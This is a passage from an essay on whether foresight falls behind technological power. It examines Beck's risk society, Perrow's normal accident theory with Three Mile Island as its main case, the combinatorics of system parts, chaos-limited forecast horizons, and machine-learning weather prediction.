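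Beck also used non-knowledge to cover several different failures. In *The politics of non-knowing*, Beck and Wehling (2012) give the 2008 financial crisis as a leading case, because bankers did not understand the products they had been selling. They also mention a few people who saw the crisis coming but whom most others dismissed as prophets of doom, so the failure was partly one of ignoring warnings. Scott Lash and Brian Wynne describe a different failure in their introduction to Beck's *Risk Society* (1992). British farm workers complained that herbicides were making them ill, and a government committee of scientists replied that the products were safe under the correct conditions of use. The workers could have told the committee that instructions went missing, that protective clothing was often inadequate and that people sprayed in the wrong weather.

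### Why this is more than a lag

The lag Jonas described could in principle close if science improved fast enough. Beck doubted that better science would help, because he blamed modern hazards on the successes of science and technology rather than their errors. He told Culver and colleagues that "even the best science, is always producing numerous alternative risks". He also thought that experts managing a complex hazard have to rely on simplified models, which add their own uncertainties.

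Beck made two claims that have different implications for the thesis. The first is that science creates new hazards. When a laboratory invents a useful compound, most of its effects on soil, fish and people are still unknown. This is a good reason to expect a steady supply of unforeseen consequences. Whether their number grows depends on how quickly science also finds and removes older hazards, which Beck did not try to measure.

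Beck's other claim is that science makes people more aware of how little they know. Suppose a country uses 1,000 chemicals and has tested all of them for causing cancer. Researchers then discover that some chemicals disrupt hormones. The country's citizens now have good reason to feel less safe, because they learn that the hormonal effects of all 1,000 chemicals are unknown. Those effects were just as unknown before the discovery, but nobody had thought to look for them. Now the country can start testing. An increase in admitted ignorance is often the first step towards better foresight, so if anything it is evidence against the thesis.

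Beck tended to present both as signs of the same crisis. They are easy to confuse because in both cases experts say "we don't know" more often than they used to.

### Is insurance a good test?

Beck often used insurance to tell the new hazards from the old. In his 2009 article he described modern threats as "no longer insurable in their ultimate effects". The test is appealing because insurers lose money when they misjudge a danger, so their behaviour may be more informative than what companies and governments say in public.

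Nuclear power seems to fit Beck's argument. American home insurance normally excludes damage from a reactor accident. Victims would rely on the Price-Anderson Act, which Congress passed in 1957 because companies would not build reactors without a limit on what they might owe. Each large plant must now carry $500 million of liability cover from a pool of private insurers. If an accident costs more than that, the owners of every large American reactor must contribute up to about $158 million per reactor, for a total of roughly $16 billion. The companies owe nothing beyond that, and Congress would have to decide whether to pay the remaining victims. In much of western Europe, a treaty revision in force since 2022 requires operators to accept liability for at least €700 million.

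The sums covered are small compared with the losses from the worst accidents. Japanese law set no limit on what the operator of the Fukushima plant might owe, but it required only ¥120 billion of financial cover. Compensation for the 2011 accident has since passed ¥10 trillion, more than eighty times as much, and the operator survived because the government supported it. Private insurers do cover reactors, but only for the first part of the loss, so Beck's claim is right with his qualification about "ultimate effects".

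The limits may not have much to do with foresight. An insurer that knew the exact odds of a ¥10 trillion accident might still refuse to cover it, because a single claim could bankrupt the firm. American experience suggests that the size of the possible loss matters at least as much as ignorance of the odds. In 1957 the private pools offered $60 million per plant, or around $700 million in today's money. Insurers now offer somewhat less than that, even though almost seventy years of operating reactors should have persuaded them to offer more if the main obstacle had been a lack of records.

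Insurers also cover losses they have not calculated. Before the attacks of September 2001, American insurers included terrorism in their general commercial policies and, according to *Terrorism Losses and All* (2012), ignored the risk. Insurers and reinsurers then paid most of the $40 billion in insured losses. Afterwards, although they knew more about terrorism, insurers excluded it from those policies, and some firms could not find separate cover at any price.

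Ericson and Doyle (2004), in *Catastrophe risk, insurance and terrorism*, studied how the insurance industry responded to terrorism and concluded that their findings challenge many of Beck's claims about insurability. The system compensated victims reasonably well, and insurers found ways to keep offering terrorism cover in many contexts. Some were willing to bet on uncertainty because it could bring windfall profits as well as ruin.

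Beck's defenders can point out that the market recovered with the government acting as what Ericson and Doyle call "the ultimate risk manager". In 2002 Congress made the federal government a temporary reinsurer of terrorism losses, and it has renewed the arrangement ever since. Even then, insurers generally regarded chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks as uninsurable, according to an OECD study reported in Global Finance's *Holes in the Safety Net*. These attacks are close to the hazards Beck had in mind. But insurers cited the potential size, spread and persistence of the damage, reasons which again concern mostly the loss and only partly its probability.

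Insurance is therefore a fair test of whether a hazard could overwhelm private wealth, but a poor test of whether people can predict it. Insurers cover some hazards that people can't predict and refuse to cover some that they can.

### Real danger and feared danger

The sociologist Klaus Rasborg, who translated *Risk Society* into Danish, objects in *'(World) risk society' or 'new rationalities of risk'?* that Beck treats risk both as real and as socially constructed. Beck did write in both ways. He described climate change as a physical threat to human existence, but he also said in the 2006 lecture that without mass media and other means of making them visible, "risks are nothing at all".

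Burgess and colleagues partly defend Beck, saying that he changed his emphasis to correct different misunderstandings and that he did regard new hazards such as climate change as real. Beck's definition of risk as the anticipation of a catastrophe could also reconcile the two views. The catastrophe may be a physical event, while the anticipation is a social fact with its own effects, such as new laws, airport searches and wars.

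Beck's definition of risk as anticipated catastrophe is coherent, but it creates a problem for anyone who cites him in support of the thesis. An anticipated catastrophe is one that somebody has already foreseen, at least as a possibility. A society with more and more risks in this sense therefore foresees more and more harm. It might foresee badly or worry about the wrong things, but the growing number of risks doesn't show that more disasters are going unforeseen. Only Beck's remarks about non-knowledge bear directly on the thesis.

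A second objection is that people now live longer and safer lives than their ancestors. World life expectancy has more than doubled since 1900, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that modern technology has made life more dangerous. Beck heard a similar objection at a conference in Britain, where a colleague asked him whether concern with the risk society was a German taste produced by security and wealth. A couple of months later, Britain had its crisis over BSE, or mad cow disease, in which the government denied that the disease could affect people and turned out to be wrong.

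Beck replied that it is "irrelevant" whether the world is objectively safer, because people who anticipate disaster feel compelled to act. That is a reasonable answer about politics, but in giving it Beck gives up the claim that harm is growing. A better reply is that life expectancy reflects only the harms that have already happened. A country's technology might save 100,000 lives a year but bring a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of a disaster that would kill 200 million people. On average, the disaster would kill 200,000 people a year, twice as many as the technology saves. Yet the country would have a 95% chance of going fifty years without the disaster, and throughout that time its people would see their lives getting longer.

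So a good safety record neither refutes Beck nor supports him. The example works only because it assumes a 1 in 1,000 chance. Beck held that nobody can calculate such chances for the hazards that matter most, so he could not easily supply the missing evidence.

### Who decides and who suffers

Beck defined danger as something nature causes and risk as something people cause. His German contemporary Niklas Luhmann instead distinguished them by who makes the decision. The same dam is a risk for the company that builds it and a danger for the families downstream, who had no say. Rasborg (2001), in *From industrial modernity to risk modernity*, complains that Beck used the two words indiscriminately.

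Luhmann's distinction raises a possible problem for Beck, since some of the apparent growth in man-made hazards could come from people attributing more of their misfortunes to human decisions, even if misfortunes are no more common. A medieval village that lost its houses to a flood might have blamed God, whereas a modern town blames the planners who allowed building on the flood plain. The modern flood then looks man-made, although the villagers had also chosen to build beside a river.

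Some modern hazards are new, such as the thinning of the ozone layer, which no medieval village could have caused. Beck's reply to Luhmann, however, was mainly political. Luhmann thought modern society consists of separate systems, such as law, science and the economy, each of which can respond to a hazard only in its own terms. Beck took this to imply that environmental problems hardly exist until protesters make noise about them, and mocked the idea with the slogan "Silence decontaminates!" He nevertheless adopted something close to Luhmann's division between those who make decisions and those affected by them, arguing in his later work that decision-makers keep the benefits of a risk and pass the harm to others as an "unseen" side effect.

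Mythen (2005), in *From 'Goods' to 'Bads'?*, disputes Beck's claim that "poverty is hierarchic, smog is democratic", by which Beck meant that modern hazards threaten rich and poor alike. Mythen argues that wealthy people can still pay to avoid most of them. When Hurricane Katrina flooded New Orleans in 2005, many of the city's poor had no transport out. Mythen also quotes the sociologist Alan Scott's remark that smog is as hierarchical as poverty "so long as some places are less smoggy than others".

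Beck largely conceded the point. By 2006 he was calling "catastrophic risk follows the poor" the first law of world risk society. Three years later he gave a more accurate account than the slogan about smog. He described climate change as both hierarchical and democratic, because it harms the poor first but becomes harder for the rich to escape as it gets worse.

The unequal distribution of harm also helps explain why people fail to foresee it. In the Seoul lecture, Beck observed that decision-makers often export danger to poorer countries or future generations. A company that will never pay for the damage has little reason to find out about it, so its failure to foresee the harm is partly due to a lack of incentive. Making the company liable might improve its foresight considerably.

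### How much of the thesis does Beck support?

Beck added a mechanism that Jonas did not develop, in which successful science keeps producing consequences that nobody has yet looked for. Progress in knowledge therefore does not automatically reduce their number. He offered much less support for the claim that the share of consequences that are unforeseen is rising. He wrote in his preface that the book "does not at all proceed along the lines of empirical social research", and it does not compare the consequences that science adds with those that scientists learn to predict. His argument about expected harm depends on rare catastrophes whose odds he thought incalculable, so he could not show that total expected harm has grown.

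Beck did not claim that institutions must always fail. He hoped that shared dangers would push governments and citizens to cooperate across borders, and he wanted people affected by a hazard to have a say in decisions about it. Lawmakers could act on much of this without better predictions, for instance by making polluters jointly liable for a river's pollution.

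## Why did Charles Perrow call some accidents normal?

While Beck wrote about whole societies, the American sociologist Charles Perrow (1925–2019) studied single plants, ships and aircraft to find out why they sometimes fail despite their safety equipment. He came to the subject through Three Mile Island, a nuclear power station in Pennsylvania where one of the two reactors partly melted in March 1979. In his 1981 article *Normal Accident at Three Mile Island*, Perrow argued that such accidents arise from the way a plant's parts affect one another. He thought better training and equipment could make them rarer but could not rule them out. His book *Normal Accidents* (1984) extended the argument to chemical plants, shipping, aviation, dams, spaceflight and weapons.

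Perrow called some accidents "normal" because a system's structure makes them inevitable sooner or later, even if they are rare. He wrote, "It is normal for us to die, but we only do it once," a line reproduced in *normal accidents, Charles Perrow, 1999* (2022), a collection of extracts from his book.

### Thirteen seconds at Three Mile Island

The reactor heated water in a sealed primary circuit. That water passed its heat to a secondary circuit, where steam drove a turbine. *Book Review Normal Accidents*, a set of course notes from Ohio University, follows Perrow's account of how four things went wrong:

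1. About a cup of water leaked from a seal in the equipment that purified the secondary circuit's water. The leak probably caused a false signal, which stopped that circuit's pumps. The turbine shut down, and the secondary circuit stopped carrying heat away from the reactor.
2. Emergency pumps started, but they were pumping against closed valves. Maintenance workers had shut the valves two days earlier, and nobody had reopened them. A repair tag hid one of the two lights that might have alerted the operators.
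3. The reactor shut itself down, but its fuel kept producing heat, as fuel does for days after the chain reaction stops. Pressure rose in the primary circuit until a relief valve opened. The valve should have closed again when the pressure fell, but it stuck open.
4. A light on the control panel suggested that the relief valve had closed. In fact the light showed only that the valve had received a signal to close.

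All this took thirteen seconds. The operators found the closed valves after eight minutes, but the relief valve stayed open for 140 minutes and let out about a third of the reactor's cooling water.

The operators had no instrument that measured the water around the core directly. They relied on the water level in the pressuriser, a tank connected to the primary circuit that holds a cushion of steam above its water. A rising level normally means the circuit has plenty of water, but this time the level rose while the core lost water, because steam was forming in the core and the relief valve was open. The operators had learned never to let the pressuriser fill completely, which engineers call "going solid", because a sudden shock could then burst the pipes. So they cut back the emergency pumps that were sending water to the core.

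Other clues reached the operators late or looked like faults. So many alarms were sounding that they had to turn some off, and at one point the computer's printout was an hour and a half behind. When hydrogen from the damaged fuel exploded in the building around the reactor, the instruments recorded a spike in pressure. An operator later testified that the crew had put it down to a possible instrument malfunction, which was a reasonable guess, since other instruments were malfunctioning. The crew got the accident under better control only after a newcomer to the control room, some two hours in, saw what the others had missed. Over half the core melted, but the building around the reactor held.

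The reactor's manufacturer, Babcock & Wilcox, blamed one faulty valve and the operators' response to it. The President's Commission also put most of the blame on the operators. Perrow answered that "the system caused the accident, not the operators," as quoted from the book in *High reliability organizations* (2019). Consultants to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the American safety regulator, also cleared the operators, but they blamed poor instruments, procedures and training, which people can improve. A light connected to the valve itself might have ended the accident within minutes. Perrow's argument holds despite this objection only if fixing one known weakness leaves many other dangerous combinations that nobody has thought of.

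### The warning from Davis-Besse

Eighteen months earlier, the same kind of valve had stuck open at Davis-Besse, another Babcock & Wilcox plant, near Toledo, Ohio. The operators there also cut back the emergency water as the pressuriser filled. The plant was running at only about nine per cent of its capacity, and they found the open valve before it could damage the core.

The engineer Babcock & Wilcox sent to investigate wrote a memo urging the company to warn other plants against cutting back the water too early. His superior took up the matter, and the memo went to the customer service division, where it sat for months. Eventually a colleague asked the responsible manager about it at the water cooler. The manager replied offhandedly, roughly that there was no problem, and the colleague could not tell whether he meant no problem with going solid or no problem with uncovering the core. The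 company sent the warning only after Three Mile Island.

An engineer at the Tennessee Valley Authority, a public power company, had separately described the dangerous sequence in detail. The regulator received his report in November 1977, acknowledged the problem and told nobody else. Babcock & Wilcox received it the following April and replied nine months later that it had already considered these matters.

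Perrow tells these stories himself but still calls the accident unforeseeable, because warnings stand out only in hindsight. Plants were sending the regulator about 2,000 reports of significant events a year. Some of the manufacturer's experts thought leaving the emergency water on was the greater danger. The new instructions issued after the accident proved dangerous at another plant and had to be revised. Operators also did not yet know what kind of leak had occurred when they had to decide whether to cut back the water.

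These reasons explain why the warning was hard to heed, but they do not make the accident unforeseeable. Engineers had predicted its most damaging step, though apparently not the full combination of failures. The industry had therefore failed to heed a warning about that step, while the people in the control room had not foreseen it. Perrow explains that each plant was tightly connected inside but only loosely connected to the rest of the industry, so a fault could spread through a plant in seconds while a memo about it took months to get through an office.

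### Complexity and coupling

Perrow called an interaction linear if it follows the expected sequence of operations or if people can easily see it coming. For example, when a crane's cable snaps above a boiler, the operator knows what will happen next, even though nobody planned it. Complex interactions follow unfamiliar or unplanned sequences that people cannot see or immediately understand. Perrow used the term "interactive complexity" for systems with many opportunities for complex interactions, although most interactions in these systems are still linear.

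One of his examples is the tanker *Dauntless Colocotronis*, which scraped a submerged wreck in the Mississippi. The gash happened to be where an oil tank met the pump room. Oil seeped into the pump room, where the heat thinned it, and then leaked past a shaft into the engine room, where it evaporated and exploded. Damage to the hull reached the engine because the compartments were next to each other, not because any designer had connected the two.

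A tightly coupled system has little slack. Its processes cannot be delayed, its steps must happen in a fixed order, and operators have few substitutes beyond those the designers provided. The steam generators at Three Mile Island could boil dry in two or three minutes, whereas other manufacturers' designs allowed fifteen or thirty. In a loosely coupled system, people have time to work out what is wrong and can often improvise.

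In a component-failure accident, one or more parts fail and the damage spreads along a path people could have expected. In a system accident, Perrow's other name for a normal accident, several failures interact in a way no one anticipated. Complexity makes the interaction hard to foresee, and tight coupling lets the failures spread before anyone can intervene.

Designers cannot check every combination of parts one by one in advance because there are too many. Perrow cites testimony that a plant like Three Mile Island had one or two thousand valves. A thousand valves form 499,500 pairs and about 166 million groups of three. Doubling the number of valves produces about four times as many pairs and eight times as many groups of three. Almost all these combinations are harmless, and engineers can use physical laws to rule out whole classes of them at once.

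### Four technologies on the grid

Perrow placed technologies on a grid according to how complex and how tightly coupled he judged them to be. He explains several of the placements in *Accidents, Normal*, an encyclopedia entry from about 2001.

| Technology | Interactions | Coupling | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dam | Linear | Tight | People can understand a failed part, but cannot isolate it before other parts fail |
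| Chemical plant | Complex | Tight | Waste heat from one stage warms another, and reactions cannot wait |
| Assembly line | Linear | Loose | A fault in the middle does not interact unexpectedly with one near the end, and work can pause |
| University | Complex | Loose | Departments affect one another in unexpected ways, but staff can replace an absent teacher or delay a decision |

Only systems that are both complex and tightly coupled are especially prone to system accidents. A dam failure can kill thousands of people, but Perrow would usually classify it as a component-failure accident. Unexpected interactions are common in universities, where people value them and have time to deal with the bad ones.

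The placements are Perrow's own judgements, and they are not always consistent. The grid puts marine transport on the linear side, but the encyclopedia entry's opening list of complex and tightly coupled systems includes it. To predict which technologies will have system accidents, a reader would need a rule for placing them on the grid that does not depend on knowing which have already had such accidents.

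### When safety devices cause accidents

Engineers usually protect a system by adding backups and alarms. Suppose a pump fails once in 1,000 times that operators need it, and its backup is equally reliable. If the failures are independent, both pumps will fail together once in a million times. But if a shared fault disables both once in 10,000 times, joint failures will be about a hundred times as common. A third pump will not help much if the same fault disables it too. At Three Mile Island, maintenance workers had left the valves in front of both emergency pumps closed.

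Added devices can also introduce faults. Perrow drew on E. W. Hagen, an editor of the journal *Nuclear Safety*, who argued that redundant parts were the main defence against shared failures and also a main source of them, because they made designs more complex. On one American Ranger mission to the moon, engineers added a testing device for safety, but it short-circuited and drained the power supply before the spacecraft arrived. The plant at Three Mile Island had recently added the misleading valve light, after the valve failed once before.

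One of Perrow's examples is a false warning produced by a check meant to make the American missile-warning system reliable. A machine continuously sent test messages to the command posts to confirm that the lines were open. The messages had the same format as a real warning but reported zero incoming missiles. In 1980 a faulty 46-cent chip began replacing zeros with twos. Bomber crews started their engines before the staff established, within three minutes, that there was no attack.

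Safety equipment may still do more good than harm. The staff knew the missile alarm was false because other sensors showed no missiles. The Ohio course notes make a similar point about emergency cooling, which probably makes reactors safer overall even though it failed to prevent the damage at Three Mile Island. Designers need to count the new failures a device may cause as well as the ones it prevents.

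### Who should be in charge?

Perrow thought complexity and tight coupling make opposite demands on an organisation. When small failures interact in unexpected ways, the operators closest to the equipment have the best chance of understanding them, and they need the freedom to depart from the manual. But when a disturbance spreads in seconds, there is no time for discussion, so someone with a view of the whole system must give orders, or everyone must follow procedures that managers set in advance.

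Three Mile Island illustrates the first demand. The operators responded to a filling pressuriser as they had learned to, and made the accident worse. Yet if every crew improvised, one crew's remedy could upset another part of the plant before anyone noticed. Perrow doubted that an organisation could be centralised and decentralised at once. Researchers on high-reliability organisations and the safety engineer Nancy Leveson are more hopeful about managing such systems.

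### What Perrow would give up

In the 1984 book, Perrow sorted technologies into three groups. He would abandon nuclear weapons and nuclear power because he thought their risks outweighed any reasonable benefit. He would put stricter limits on marine transport and genetic engineering, which he thought were too useful to give up. He would keep and improve the rest, including chemical plants, aircraft, air traffic control, dams and mines.

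Perrow would keep chemical plants but abandon nuclear plants, although both are complex and tightly coupled. This is because he also considered how many people an accident could kill and how much it would cost to do without the technology. In 1981 he pointed out that American utilities had more than twice as much spare non-nuclear capacity as their nuclear plants produced. Someone could therefore accept his account of accidents but reject his advice on nuclear power, for instance because coal seems worse.

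By the time of the encyclopedia entry, Perrow was also recommending less drastic measures. Operators could run smaller plants, move them away from cities or store spent fuel where a fault in the reactor would not affect it. Governments could make companies pay the full cost of their accidents. He even thought people might in time find ways to make nuclear plants highly reliable.

### Does greater power bring greater complexity?

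Perrow's theory concerns the structure of systems and does not by itself imply that foresight falls behind as power grows. It supports that claim only if more powerful technologies also tend to be more complex and more tightly coupled.

Efforts to save money or improve efficiency can make a system more prone to accidents. Reusing waste heat makes a chemical plant more efficient but connects stages that used to be separate. Perrow wrote that American power companies took a reactor design from the navy and enlarged it to an unsafe size to save money, whereas Canada's reactors were reportedly more forgiving but less efficient. Complexity can also build up with age. In one sample of oil refineries, the largest and most complex were about seventy years old, and their owners had modified them many times, starting before any worker could remember. This resembles the accumulation that worried Jonas,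 but at a single site.

But greater power can come with a simpler design. A jet engine is less complex than the piston engine it replaced. Air traffic controllers handle far more flights than they once did, but separation rules and narrow routes have loosened the connections between aircraft. Perrow thought that many technologies started out complex and tightly coupled, and that almost all became more linear or more loosely coupled as people gained experience with them. This is strong evidence against any general law that more power requires more complexity.

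He nevertheless thought that risky systems had become larger and more numerous, partly because competition pushed companies to run them faster and with more dangerous materials. This growth could raise expected harm even if each design improved. Catastrophes remain rare because they also need bad luck. After a gas leak killed thousands of people in Bhopal, India, in 1984, the American government counted seventeen releases in the United States over twenty years that could have been as deadly. In each case some other condition was missing, such as wind in the wrong direction or a crowded neighbourhood nearby.

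### Testing the theory

Critics have long complained that Perrow gave no way to measure complexity or coupling. The geographer Robert Kates wrote in 1986 that the lack of clear criteria made the examples seem "anecdotal, inconsistent, and subjective". Frederick Wolf, a chemical engineer, tried to fix this by studying 36 oil refineries that operated between 1992 and 1997. Sammarco, an engineer at a US government mine-safety laboratory, describes the study in a 2003 dissertation.

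Wolf measured a refinery's complexity by the number of different states it could be in, which he calculated by multiplying the possibilities across the whole plant. If temperature, pressure and flow at one junction can each be low, normal or high, that junction has 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 possible states. Two such junctions have 27 × 27 = 729, and ten have more than 200 trillion. Wolf judged coupling by the type of process, treating continuous production as more tightly coupled than batch production.

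Refineries that were both complex and tightly coupled had more accidental releases of hazardous material, and more fires and explosions. Perrow's theory predicts this, but so do other theories. The most complex refineries were also the largest and oldest, and a large, old refinery has more pipes that can leak. Wolf also counted accidents in general, whereas Perrow's theory is about accidents in which failures interact unexpectedly.

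*Normal accident theory validated* (Wolf, 2002) examined 70 American refineries from 1993 to 1997 and found a link between a refinery's resources and its accidental releases (p = 0.01). Chance alone would produce a link at least that strong in about one in a hundred such samples. Wolf suggested that tight coupling may result from managers' budgets as well as from technology. If so, a company could loosen some of its systems by spending more on them.

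In *Operationalizing normal accident theory for safety-related computer systems*, Sammarco tried to develop a measure that designers could use before building anything. He was concerned about computer-controlled mining machines, but he tested his method on a simulated office lighting controller. Thirty-two volunteers carried out the same three sets of tasks on a simpler and a more complex version of the controller, then rated how predictable, observable and usable each was. Sammarco discarded four people's answers as unreliable.

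He drew each version as a network of variables and calculated fifteen measures of its complexity. One is the number of independent paths through the network, which equals the number of links minus the number of points, plus two. A chain of four points has three links and therefore one path, and adding two links gives it three paths. Five of the measures correlated with the volunteers' ratings, with correlations between 0.27 and 0.54, where 1 is a perfect match. On the first set of tasks, the median rating for predictability was 2.42 out of 5 for the complex version and 4.38 for the simpler one.

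This is direct evidence that people find more interconnected systems harder to predict, at least in one small case. However, Sammarco did not measure coupling, and the experiment involved no accidents, so it can't show how often this difficulty leads to harm.

Hopkins, in *The limits of normal accident theory*, argues that the theory covers very few accidents, defines its concepts poorly and is wrong in some crucial respects. Perrow largely agreed with the first point. He thought component failures were far more common than system accidents, and he did not count Bhopal, the Chernobyl reactor explosion, the loss of the space shuttle *Challenger* or the *Exxon Valdez* oil spill as system accidents. He thought people had made large, avoidable mistakes in all four. Yet MIT Technology Review's *Normal Accidents* (2000) says the same four disasters bore out his warnings "perfectly". People who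 cite the theory to support the claim that technological power outgrows foresight often apply it too broadly in the same way.

A more basic problem is that perhaps no evidence could count against the theory. Silvast and Kelman (2013), in *Is the Normal Accidents perspective falsifiable?*, give two reasons to think so. First, a period without a normal accident, however long, does not show that one will never happen. Second, whether an accident counts as normal depends on where the analyst draws the system's boundary. Three Mile Island fits the theory if the system is the plant, because several failures there interacted in a way that baffled the operators. But if the system is the whole industry, the accident looks much more like an ordinary failure, partly because a known warning never reached the people who needed it.

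Silvast and Kelman would still teach the theory, because designers and operators often behave as if it were false. Its comparative claims are easier to test than its claim of inevitability. If complex, tightly coupled plants had no more system accidents than simple ones of similar size and age, Perrow would be wrong that complexity and tight coupling matter. In 1981 he predicted another sixteen or so serious accidents or near accidents at American reactors within five years, or one for every 25 years of a reactor's operation. No American power reactor melted down in that period, but he had not defined a near accident precisely enough for anyone to check the forecast.

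### The year 2000

The 1999 edition of the book discussed the Year 2000 computer problem. Many programs stored only the last two digits of the year, so on 1 January 2000 they might treat 2000 as 1900. Banks, power stations and telephone networks could all fail at once, and their failures might interact. Perrow thought widespread breakdowns would show that society's systems were too computerised and too closely linked. If little happened, he wrote, it would mean either that the systems depended on one another less than people had believed or, more likely, that the preparations had worked.

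Some cash machines, credit card systems and power plants had problems, but the failures stayed isolated. In the encyclopedia entry, Perrow credited the repairs with preventing a worldwide normal accident, but he also concluded, contrary to his earlier fears, that "the world is not as tightly coupled as many of us thought". He now believed the theory suited single systems, such as a plant or an aircraft, which might be only loosely connected to one another. Larger networks could offer alternative routes that no engineer had planned.

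We cannot tell from the quiet night how much danger there had been, because people had acted on the warnings. Jonas's prophecies of doom are hard to check for the same reason. Italy and Russia prepared comparatively little and also avoided serious trouble, though they relied less on computers than the United States did. This suggests that loose coupling was at least part of the explanation. Either way, programmers had foreseen the fault years earlier, and governments and companies had listened to them.

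## Must foresight grow more slowly than power?

Jonas believed that predictive knowledge cannot match the scale of human action, but he never proved it. Perrow's count of valve combinations suggests one possible proof, that foresight must fall behind if the things to predict multiply faster than the means of predicting them. The mathematics of chaos and a model of how finely tuned designs fail suggest two others. The mathematics is sound in each case, so the dispute is about how often the assumptions hold in practice.

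### More parts, many more combinations

A system with n parts has n(n − 1)/2 pairs of parts and n(n − 1)(n − 2)/6 groups of three.

| Parts | Pairs | Groups of three |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4,950 | 161,700 |
| 200 | 19,900 | 1,313,400 |

A laboratory that can test 4,950 pairs a year can cover every pair among 100 parts. If the number of parts and the laboratory's staff both double, it can test 9,900 pairs a year, about half the new total. A laboratory that began by testing every group of three would cover only about a quarter of the groups after the same changes. To keep up with a doubling of parts, the first laboratory would need about four times its original staff and the second about eight times.

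This argument supports a stronger version of the thesis than Jonas or Beck could defend, because the share of pairs left untested rises along with their number. But it assumes that every part can affect every other. If each part interacts with only six others, 100 parts have 300 interacting pairs and 200 parts have 600, so the doubled laboratory keeps up easily. Many machines are like this, and Perrow's interactive complexity depends partly on how far a system departs from this pattern. Chemicals that farms and factories release into the same river are a harder case, since any of them can mix with any other. Even then, a chemist who understands why two substances react can predict the behavior of many similar pairs without testing them.

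### Errors that keep doubling

A chaotic system shows sensitive dependence on initial conditions, which means that two almost identical starting states soon lead to very different results. Nobody can measure a starting state exactly, so every forecast begins with a small error, and in a chaotic system that error grows exponentially. A standard formula gives the time until the forecast becomes useless:

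T = (1/λ) ln(Δ/δ)

T is the forecast horizon, δ is the initial error, and Δ is the largest error the forecaster can tolerate. The Lyapunov exponent, λ, is the rate at which errors grow, and ln is the natural logarithm. If errors double every two days, λ is about 0.35 per day. A forecaster who starts with an error of 0.1 degrees and can tolerate 3.2 degrees reaches that limit after five doublings, or ten days. Measuring ten times more accurately adds about 6.6 days, and a thousand times more accurately adds about 20.

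Suppose people's power and the accuracy of their instruments both double every decade. After a century, each has grown about a thousandfold, but the horizon is only 20 days longer. This is a real reason for foresight to lag behind power, and it applies even to systems with very few parts, since three variables are enough for chaos.

*Predictability*, a review of the mathematics, describes the formula as too naive for realistic systems, partly because it holds only for very small errors. Turbulent fluids may be harder to forecast than the formula implies. In *Butterfly Effects in Turbulence*, Valadão, Aurell and colleagues (2026) revisit the meteorologist Edward Lorenz's 1969 suggestion that some fluids cannot be predicted beyond a fixed time, however small the initial error.

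The reason is that small eddies change faster than large ones. In the standard theory of turbulence, an eddy half as wide changes in about 63% of the time. If errors take four days to spoil a forecast of the largest eddies, they take about 2.5 days at half that width and 1.6 days at a quarter. Measuring smaller and smaller eddies therefore extends the forecast by less each time, and its total length never passes 10.8 days. Measurements far finer than the smallest eddies would help in principle, but Valadão and colleagues calculate that the accuracy required is unrealistic for air. At such small scales, the random motion of molecules also disturbs the forecast.

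### How far ahead can people forecast the weather?

Weather forecasting lets us measure foresight unusually well, because forecasters compare their predictions with the actual weather every day. *The quiet revolution of numerical weather prediction* (Bauer, Thorpe and Brunet, 2015) reports that forecasts for three to ten days ahead have improved by about one day per decade. A six-day forecast in 2015 was as accurate as a five-day forecast in 2005. *Some aspects of the improvement in skill of numerical weather prediction* (Simmons and Hollingsworth) had earlier found the same gain over a decade in the northern hemisphere, and a one-day gain in only three years in the southern hemisphere. Bauer and colleagues credit satellites with closing the gap between the hemispheres.

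The formula predicts that forecasts gain a steady number of days each decade if initial errors shrink by the same proportion each decade. If errors double every two days, a forecaster gains a day by starting with an error 29% smaller. Meanwhile, forecasters' computers have become exponentially faster.

Many meteorologists have thought that detailed forecasts could never reach much beyond two weeks. The figure goes back to a 1966 study by Jule Charney and colleagues, in which errors in an early computer model of the atmosphere doubled every five days. *What is the predictability limit of midlatitude weather?* (Zhang and colleagues, 2019) put the practical limit at around ten days and estimated that a tenfold cut in the starting error would extend it by up to five days.

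Vonich and Hakim (2025), in *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*, used past weather to test the two-week limit on forecasts. They ran GraphCast, a machine-learning weather model, from the recorded state of the atmosphere and compared its forecast with what followed. Then they adjusted the starting state slightly to reduce the error, and repeated the process many times for each of 732 starting times in 2020. The adjustments were about as large as the typical errors in such records, yet they cut the ten-day forecast error by an average of 86%. In 61 of these cases, adjusted over a longer period, the forecasts stayed useful for 27.5 days.

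Nobody can use this method to forecast next month's weather, because it requires knowing that weather in advance. Adding the average adjustment to every starting state reduced errors by only 1–2%, so nearly all the benefit came from corrections specific to each date. The corrections helped another AI model, Pangu-Weather, much less, reducing its four-day forecast error by 21%, compared with 62% for GraphCast. Some of the corrections must therefore have compensated for GraphCast's own faults.

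In a follow-up, *Distinguishing Initial-Condition and Model Error Using Machine-Learning Weather Models* (2026), Vonich and Hakim adjusted GraphCast itself instead of the starting state. The forecasts improved about as much, which confirms that the original result could not separate errors in the data from errors in the model. They then allowed changes to the starting state only if these also improved Pangu-Weather's forecasts. This narrowed the gap between the two models' average improvements from 64% to 10%. Forecasters can probably find real errors in the starting state in hindsight, but they still need a way to find them in time.

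It is also unclear whether AI models can test Lorenz's limit. *Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade in Probabilistic Machine Learning Weather Prediction Models* (Chen, Oskarsson and colleagues, 2026) examines four models that forecast well but struggle to reproduce the rapid early growth of small errors, known as the butterfly effect. *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past* (Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues, 2026) traces the problem to training data that omit small, fast details. The team trained neural networks on a simplified system with 8 slow variables and 256 fast ones. Networks given every variable at short intervals reproduced something like the butterfly effect, but they forecast the slow variables about seven times worse than networks given only the slow variables at longer intervals.

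A model that lacks the butterfly effect is a poor guide to how much that effect limits forecasts of the real atmosphere. Vonich and Hakim reply that they compared their forecasts with real weather, and suggest that small errors may affect large weather patterns only weakly. That may be right, but a method that uses the outcome to set the starting state can build some information about the outcome into it. The two-week limit is now less certain in theory, but forecasters have not yet passed it in practice.

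The success of these models is evidence that a lack of precedent limits prediction less than Jonas supposed. Hassanzadeh and colleagues mention an old estimate that forecasting from past records alone would require 10³⁰ years of data, whereas today's AI models learn from about 40 years. The estimate was based on finding a past day that closely matched the present one. Neural networks instead learn general patterns that they can apply to days unlike any on record, although they still predict some unprecedented extremes poorly.

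### Designs tuned to the expected

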